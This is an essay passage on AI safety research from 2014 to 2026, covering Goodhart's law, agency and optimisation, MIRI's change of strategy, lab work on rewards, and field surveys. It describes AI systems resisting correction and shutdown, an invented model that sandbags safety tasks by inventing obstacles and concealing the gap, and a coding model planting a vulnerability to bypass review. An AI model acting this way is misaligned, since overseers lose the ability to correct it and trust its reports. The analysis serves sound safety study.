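Some researchers argued that the two accounts of the danger describe successive steps in one process. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) begins with the training objective, which can't capture everything developers want because people's preferences are vague and sometimes contradictory. Training also never satisfies the objective exactly, because the network may be unable to represent the best solution, the data are limited, and developers stop training before it finds the best solution available. For example, an image classifier trained on photographs of insects among leaves may learn to treat leaves as a sign of an insect.

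The next step uses recent theorems on Goodhart's law. In these theorems, as in Kwa and colleagues' result, the effect of strong optimisation depends on how common very large errors in the proxy are. As such errors become more common relative to very large values of the true goal, harder optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences leaves out many things, each of which could go badly wrong.

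The last step of the argument concerns agency. A system that plans and acts over long periods can score higher if it stays switched on, acquires resources and avoids correction by humans, so strong training will favour these behaviours. Developers can't simply train against them, because "do not seek power" is as hard to specify as any other goal and training might not instil it. The flawed target gives the system a wrong goal, which agency then leads it to defend. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a fixed limit on optimisation, which they could impose by stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

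The argument explains well why someone who worries about flawed targets should also worry about agents. Its weakest step is the claim about defaults, because the theorems hold only for particular kinds of error, and Kwa and colleagues mostly found the less dangerous kind when they examined two real reward models. The proposed limit also has a problem, because if the argument is right that nobody can find the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, nobody can know whether a given limit is low enough.

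Whether training favours resistance also depends on how often developers interrupt an agent and what reward it then receives. Suppose that they interrupt it in one training task out of 100, and that it receives no reward when they do. An agent that could always prevent the interruption would receive about 1 per cent more reward, and with enough training it might learn to do so. If developers gave an interrupted agent the reward it would otherwise have received, the advantage would disappear, though designing such compensation raises the difficulties that MIRI found with shutdown buttons. If they never interrupted the agent during training, resisting would bring no direct reward, and any resistance would have to come from what the agent had learned elsewhere.

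### Is agency a real category?

In June 2026 SJ Beard, a researcher on existential risk, argued that agency, the concept on which much of this debate relied, is not a natural kind. A natural kind is a category with a clear boundary in the world itself. Gold is one, because every atom of it has 79 protons. Beard thinks agency is more like the category of weeds, which are just plants that somebody doesn't want. In Beard's view, the concept usefully summarises many facts about how a system processes information and makes decisions, but it works best when people apply it to each other and may mislead when they apply it to AI.

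Beard did not claim that AI is safe. The worry was that people who treat agents as a fundamental type of thing tend to assume that all agents are becoming perfect maximisers, and that the muddled agency of people and current AI is an incomplete version of the real thing. This assumption could also become self-fulfilling, because an AI may learn from what people write about how agents behave, and developers may train it on the assumption that it has a single goal. By contrast, when Leo Szilard reportedly told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them, the advice made them more careful but did not change how the uranium behaved.

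Several readers thought Beard had argued against the wrong idea. One said that utility maximisation is not central to agency, and that a person can explain agency well without mentioning it. Another suggested separating maximisers from the broader class of systems that pursue goals, since an argument against maximisers does not remove the concern about the broader class. Beard accepted that the focus on maximisers might have been misplaced.

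The second reader also cited Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, who gives three reasons for studying goal-directed systems whatever agency turns out to be. People are worried about systems with bad goals, they want AI to achieve goals for them, and preventing harm from systems with bad goals is itself a goal. Beard agreed, but replied that the last two reasons concern what people choose to do with AI. Societies restrain companies and governments through checks and balances, loose mission statements and social norms, without giving any of them a precise objective, and perhaps they could treat AI similarly. Beard admitted to having no worked-out proposal.

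The reader answered that somebody would build an AI to run a company for profit regardless of what safety researchers thought. This is Kosoy's strongest point, because it holds even if agency is only a useful description. By 2026 companies were selling systems that pursued goals, and such a system could delete a customer's files by mistake whether or not agency has a sharp boundary.

Beard was less persuaded by Veedrac's claim that the danger lies in optimisation. Large systems that optimise for one thing tend to collapse, Beard argued, so pure optimisation is rare outside the basic laws of physics. Beard added that if people did build very strong optimisers, their optimisation, more than their agency, might destroy us, but nobody has to build them. The first part of this reply is not very reassuring, since Gao and colleagues' chatbots got worse under ordinary amounts of optimisation pressure.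 The second part returns to the commercial incentives the reader had raised.

### An agent that does worse safety research

An invented case shows how people can interpret the same behaviour differently under the two ways of thinking. Suppose a company gives its model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research on making AI more capable. The model completes 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety tasks and 16 per cent in the others. In the safety tasks it sometimes abandons working solutions and invents obstacles, and it never mentions that it is doing worse.

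Random error would not easily explain this, because a model that was merely a hot mess should fail equally often on both versions of a task, apart from chance. The gap of 6 percentage points is consistent, which makes it bias in Hägele and colleagues' terms. But it accounts for only a small part of the failures, because the model also misses 84 per cent of the items when the company presents the work as capabilities research.

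Someone who starts from agency will see a system acting on its own preferences and hiding this. The model might, for example, object to teaching other models to evade monitors. On this reading, the concealment makes the case alarming, because an open refusal would let people discuss the objection. Developers should find out what the model objects to, give it an acceptable way to refuse, and avoid relying on it to check its own successors. Bengio and colleagues could add that a system with no preferences about the research would have no reason to hold back.

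Someone who starts from optimisation will look first at the training. If the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the rewards may have favoured it. For example, a grader might have rewarded the model for avoiding work that sounded harmful, and scored a plausible excuse as highly as an honest refusal. The remedy would then be to change what the grader rewards and check whether the gap closes in later versions.

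Both readings could be true, since faulty rewards could have produced a model that hides its objections. Telling them apart would take further experiments, such as explicitly permitting the model to refuse, or retraining it with a grader that penalises false excuses.

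## 2014 to 2026: where the research effort went

Published strategies, surveys and project counts give a rough idea of what AI safety researchers worked on between 2014 and 2026, which need not have changed when their arguments did. The clearest change was from theory to experiments on existing models. There is much weaker evidence of a move from agency to optimisation, partly because the same few theorists had been working on both.

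### MIRI gives up on theory

MIRI is the easiest organisation to follow because it has often explained its plans in public. From 2013 it concentrated on the theory of agents, the subject of its early agendas, and in 2017 it turned to a largely unpublished programme that involved more engineering. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), one aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, hoped to build AI that people could align without relying on gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments.

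By December 2020 Soares thought this project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He also thought they had been moving too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive.

Some MIRI researchers had kept working on agents. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" drop the usual assumption that an agent has a fixed boundary. One can treat a driver as the agent and the car as part of the environment, or the two together as one agent on a road. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. For example, someone who considers only coins with a fixed bias will never work out that a coin alternates between heads and tails, however many tosses they see.

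The public reaction to ChatGPT then suggested a different plan to MIRI. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but politicians and the public were taking the risk of extinction more seriously than those leaders had expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. In its communications strategy, MIRI wrote that its new objective was to "shut it down", meaning to stop the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

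Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to Bourgon's update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. Thiergart wanted MIRI to have more empirical staff and to make technical arguments to regulators and laboratories rather than philosophical ones to the public.

In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but had grown more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. In August Abram Demski, whose distinction between selection and control came out of this kind of research, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been without a job for a little over a month and had no new funding yet.

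MIRI's spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was at its largest, fell to $5.4 million in 2022 after it scaled back, and recovered to about $7.1 million in 2025. By the end of that year, MIRI had a governance team and a communications team of about seven people, and supported only "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" (MIRI, 2025). Its projected 2026 research budget of $2.3 million also had to cover most of the governance work. Donors funded the new strategy, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

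MIRI's leaders still feared agents. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the centre of the 2025 campaign, argues that powerful AI will push hard towards goals nobody chose. The leaders gave up on the theory of agents because they thought time was running out, so its decline at MIRI is poor evidence that researchers had stopped believing the older argument.

A few researchers and small groups continued to study the theory of agents or closely related questions, including Kosoy, John Wentworth, the research group Dovetail, and ALTER, an organisation in Israel. In mid-2024 ALTER reported continuing work on infra-Bayesianism and hoped for a new funding stream from ARIA, a British government research agency.

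### Rewards and oversight at the laboratories

Over the same years, researchers at the large AI companies studied how training goes wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from DeepMind, described systems that satisfy the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its author intended, like a student who gets a good mark by copying homework. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) examined goal misgeneralisation, the failure seen in the CoinRun experiments. In the same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when a chatbot is optimised too hard against a reward model.

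This work grew unevenly. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team and gave it four years to work out how to align AI far more capable than people. The company disbanded the team in 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, and Fortune (2024) quoted his remark that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

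Anca Dragan, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, described the change in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). According to Dragan, the worry in 2015 was that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it had no information that anyone cared about it. Researchers then switched from writing reward functions by hand to learning them from human feedback. By 2024 Gemini could easily say that the owner would want to keep the house of cards, but developers had no reliable way to turn this knowledge into a training objective. A small change in the wording of a question could reverse a model's answer about what was acceptable.

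Dragan spends much of the talk on faulty rewards, including a hypothetical chatbot that learns to put emojis in everything because raters liked a few of them. But she expects the serious danger to begin when models can pursue goals coherently in situations unlike their training. In her main example, a flawed reward has taught a coding model to value getting its changes accepted. The model's ability to plan makes this goal dangerous, because once people give it wider access, its best move is to plant a vulnerability that lets it submit changes without review.

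### What researchers said they expected

The earliest surveys of AI experts are little help here, because they covered how likely a catastrophe was and not how it would happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* contrasts them with a survey about particular scenarios by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett. In August 2020 the three asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, at organisations including MIRI and Bostrom's institute, how likely each scenario was, supposing that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. They received 75 replies.

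One scenario was a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to take over the world, as in *Superintelligence*. Two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*: many AIs that have learned to seek influence, and AIs that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The remaining two were war and deliberate misuse. The median answer for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other scenarios" it was 20 per cent.

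Respondents disagreed widely despite these similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, and 89 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to each of at least two scenarios. Most were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

On average, respondents gave 16 per cent to the single hostile system, 16 per cent to the influence-seekers and 18 per cent to the easily measured goals. If the first two count as dangers from agency and the third as a danger from optimisation, agency still led by 32 per cent to 18. This division is rough, since AIs that pursue measurable goals may be agents too. But the results don't suggest that the field had stopped seeing agents as a danger by 2020.

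The most direct evidence of a change is that 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. Carlier and colleagues point out that these respondents did not necessarily find it less plausible. The probabilities had to add up to 100 per cent, and most of the other scenarios had become prominent only in about the previous four years, so taking a new scenario seriously meant lowering the estimate for an old one. The *Superintelligence* scenario also included a single system and a rapid takeover, and a respondent could have come to doubt either without doubting that the danger came from an agent.

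In November 2022, DeepMind's safety team published *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a review of researchers' accounts of AI catastrophe that sorts them by technical cause and by the path from that cause to disaster. The cause can be specification gaming, which the team defines as bad feedback on the training data, or goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the feedback is good. The path can run through a misaligned system that seeks power, or through many interconnected systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

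Five of the accounts, including those by Carlsmith, Ngo and Shah, combined both causes with the power-seeking path, as did the team's own consensus. The team expected developers to scale up existing models and train them on human feedback, which would produce a system that judges plans by their outcomes, has the wrong goal and hides this. It concluded that alignment researchers may agree more about the sources of risk than their disputes suggest. In its scheme, the two ways of thinking describe different stages of one process, which begins with a fault in training and ends with an agent.

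In the comments, one reader asked why the story needed a power-seeking planner, since training on human feedback already rewards answers that fool the people rating them, and a disaster caused by badly chosen measures requires fewer assumptions. A member of the team replied with a personal estimate of about 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. The reply also gave a practical reason to focus on deception: if an AI knows it is doing something its designers didn't intend, researchers can try to extract that knowledge, which is easier than specifying everything people value. This is a good reason to work on deception first, but it does not make deception more likely.

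### The balance in 2025

The fullest count of technical work comes from Arb Research, whose third annual "shallow review" covers the year to the end of November 2025. It sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas, up from about 300 links the year before, though Arb says that it also looked harder. A companion page, *Orthodox Problems*, from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, counts how many agendas might help with each of several long-standing problems:

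| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralise in new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Different goals lead to the same dangerous means | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
| Agents resist correction | 6 |

The table can support either view of the field, depending on how one sorts the rows. The two problems about getting the target right, misgeneralised goals and the specification of values, have 53 entries between them. The classic problems of agents, in the last three rows, have 22. But a system that fools or hacks its supervisors also sounds like an agent, and adding those two rows brings the total for agency to 61. The same agenda can appear in several rows, and Arb was guessing at what each agenda would achieve if it succeeded.

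The counts of published work are more informative. Arb lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and 33 on reverse-engineering what networks compute. The review's page on evaluations lists 34 papers that test what models can do and 13 on how well they act on their own. Another 22 outputs concern "control", the study of how to get useful work from an AI that may be trying to sabotage it. Arb found only four outputs on mild optimisation, which includes quantilizers and is the most direct response to the fear of strong optimisation. One would expect far more if researchers had mainly been following the argument that optimisation is the danger.

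Arb also treats the theory of optimisation and the theory of agents as a single agenda. Its entry for agent foundations covers "agency, optimization strength, decision theory, abstractions, concepts", all building blocks for a mathematical account of alignment. A researcher who left this work to run experiments on language models stopped working on both theories.

The largest effort by headcount is what Arb calls "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on it full-time "in some sense", mostly in the teams that turn a newly trained model into a product. That figure includes a good deal of ordinary product development. Arb's estimate for weak-to-strong generalization, the study of how weaker models can supervise stronger ones, is between 2 and 20 people. By these estimates, the most common way of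 making models safer is to optimise them against some measure of good behaviour, and Goodhart's law is a warning about that procedure.

Arb spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information and mostly captured work that was ready to be written up as a paper. Its count therefore understates theoretical work that takes years to produce a result, and it omits research that companies keep private.

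### Why the work changed

The simplest explanation is that researchers could now run experiments. Anyone with a language model and a reward model can increase the optimisation pressure and see what happens, whereas nobody has had an expected utility maximiser to test. Rohin Shah makes a related point in his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, which separate a development model, describing how people will build powerful AI, from a risk model, describing how it leads to catastrophe. Without a development model, a proposed solution may not apply to any real system, and the picture of a utility maximiser doesn't include one.

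Newcomers also had more guidance towards practical work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), written partly for people new to the subject, includes an appendix of concrete directions for empirical research. In 2026 Hägele and colleagues' "hot mess" study recommended work on reward hacking and badly specified goals. It is hard to know how many people followed this advice.

The arrival of people trained in machine learning is a plausible second cause. Arb estimates that the field is growing by about 20 per cent a year. At that rate, it would be about two and a half times as large after five years, and roughly 60 per cent of its members would be new even if nobody had left. The focus of research could therefore shift without any individual researcher changing their mind. But the growth rate doesn't show where the newcomers trained, and the claim that most came from machine learning is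 based more on impressions than on counts.

Laboratories also had a commercial reason to pay for research on rewards. A chatbot that flatters its users or switches languages halfway through an answer annoys customers, so a company has reason to fix it even if its managers never think about catastrophe. Dragan's examples and the size of the post-training teams fit this explanation. But commercial motives can't fully explain the shift, because groups with no product moved in the same direction. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit, planned to hire one to three more empirical researchers in 2026 to study the personas that AI models adopt.

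The field's culture may also have mattered. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge each other's research. They describe a growing tendency to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. That would favour work on faults that can be measured and repaired over open-ended questions about what an agent is. But they are philosophers arguing for a broader definition of the field, and they do not measure whether its boundaries changed anyone's choice of project.

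These causes would have operated at the same time, and nobody has separated their effects. One could start by asking researchers why they changed topics and comparing answers from companies, universities and non-profits. The 2020 survey covered what people believed about risk, but not how those beliefs affected their work.

### A limit measured by text prediction

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued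 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

To calculate perplexity, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms, and undo the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If that probability rises to one in two, the model's perplexity falls to 2. A limit would therefore set a minimum perplexity for models until their developer has shown adequate safeguards.

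The measure has some advantages. It is a single number that anyone with the model and a suitable text can calculate, and nobody has to judge the model's answers. Models that predict text better have also generally been better at other tasks, so a limit could slow overall progress without regulators having to list every dangerous skill.

A limit on perplexity could have the effect Kaplan describes. Suppose a company has a model with a perplexity of 4, the lowest allowed, and trains it further with rewards for finishing long programming tasks. The model may become a much better agent while its perplexity stays the same, or even rises because it no longer writes like the people whose text it learned from. A company that had reached the limit would have a strong reason to use its spare computing power this way.

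This is Goodhart's law again, with perplexity as the proxy for dangerous ability. A rule meant to restrain optimisation could end up encouraging agency by shifting training towards reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues linked that kind of training to reward-seeking, whereas prediction alone gives a model little reason to steer events.

The limit might still help, since reinforcement learning builds on what a model has learned from text, and a weaker model may give it less to build on. How much it would help depends on how far rewards can improve a model whose predictions have stopped getting better.
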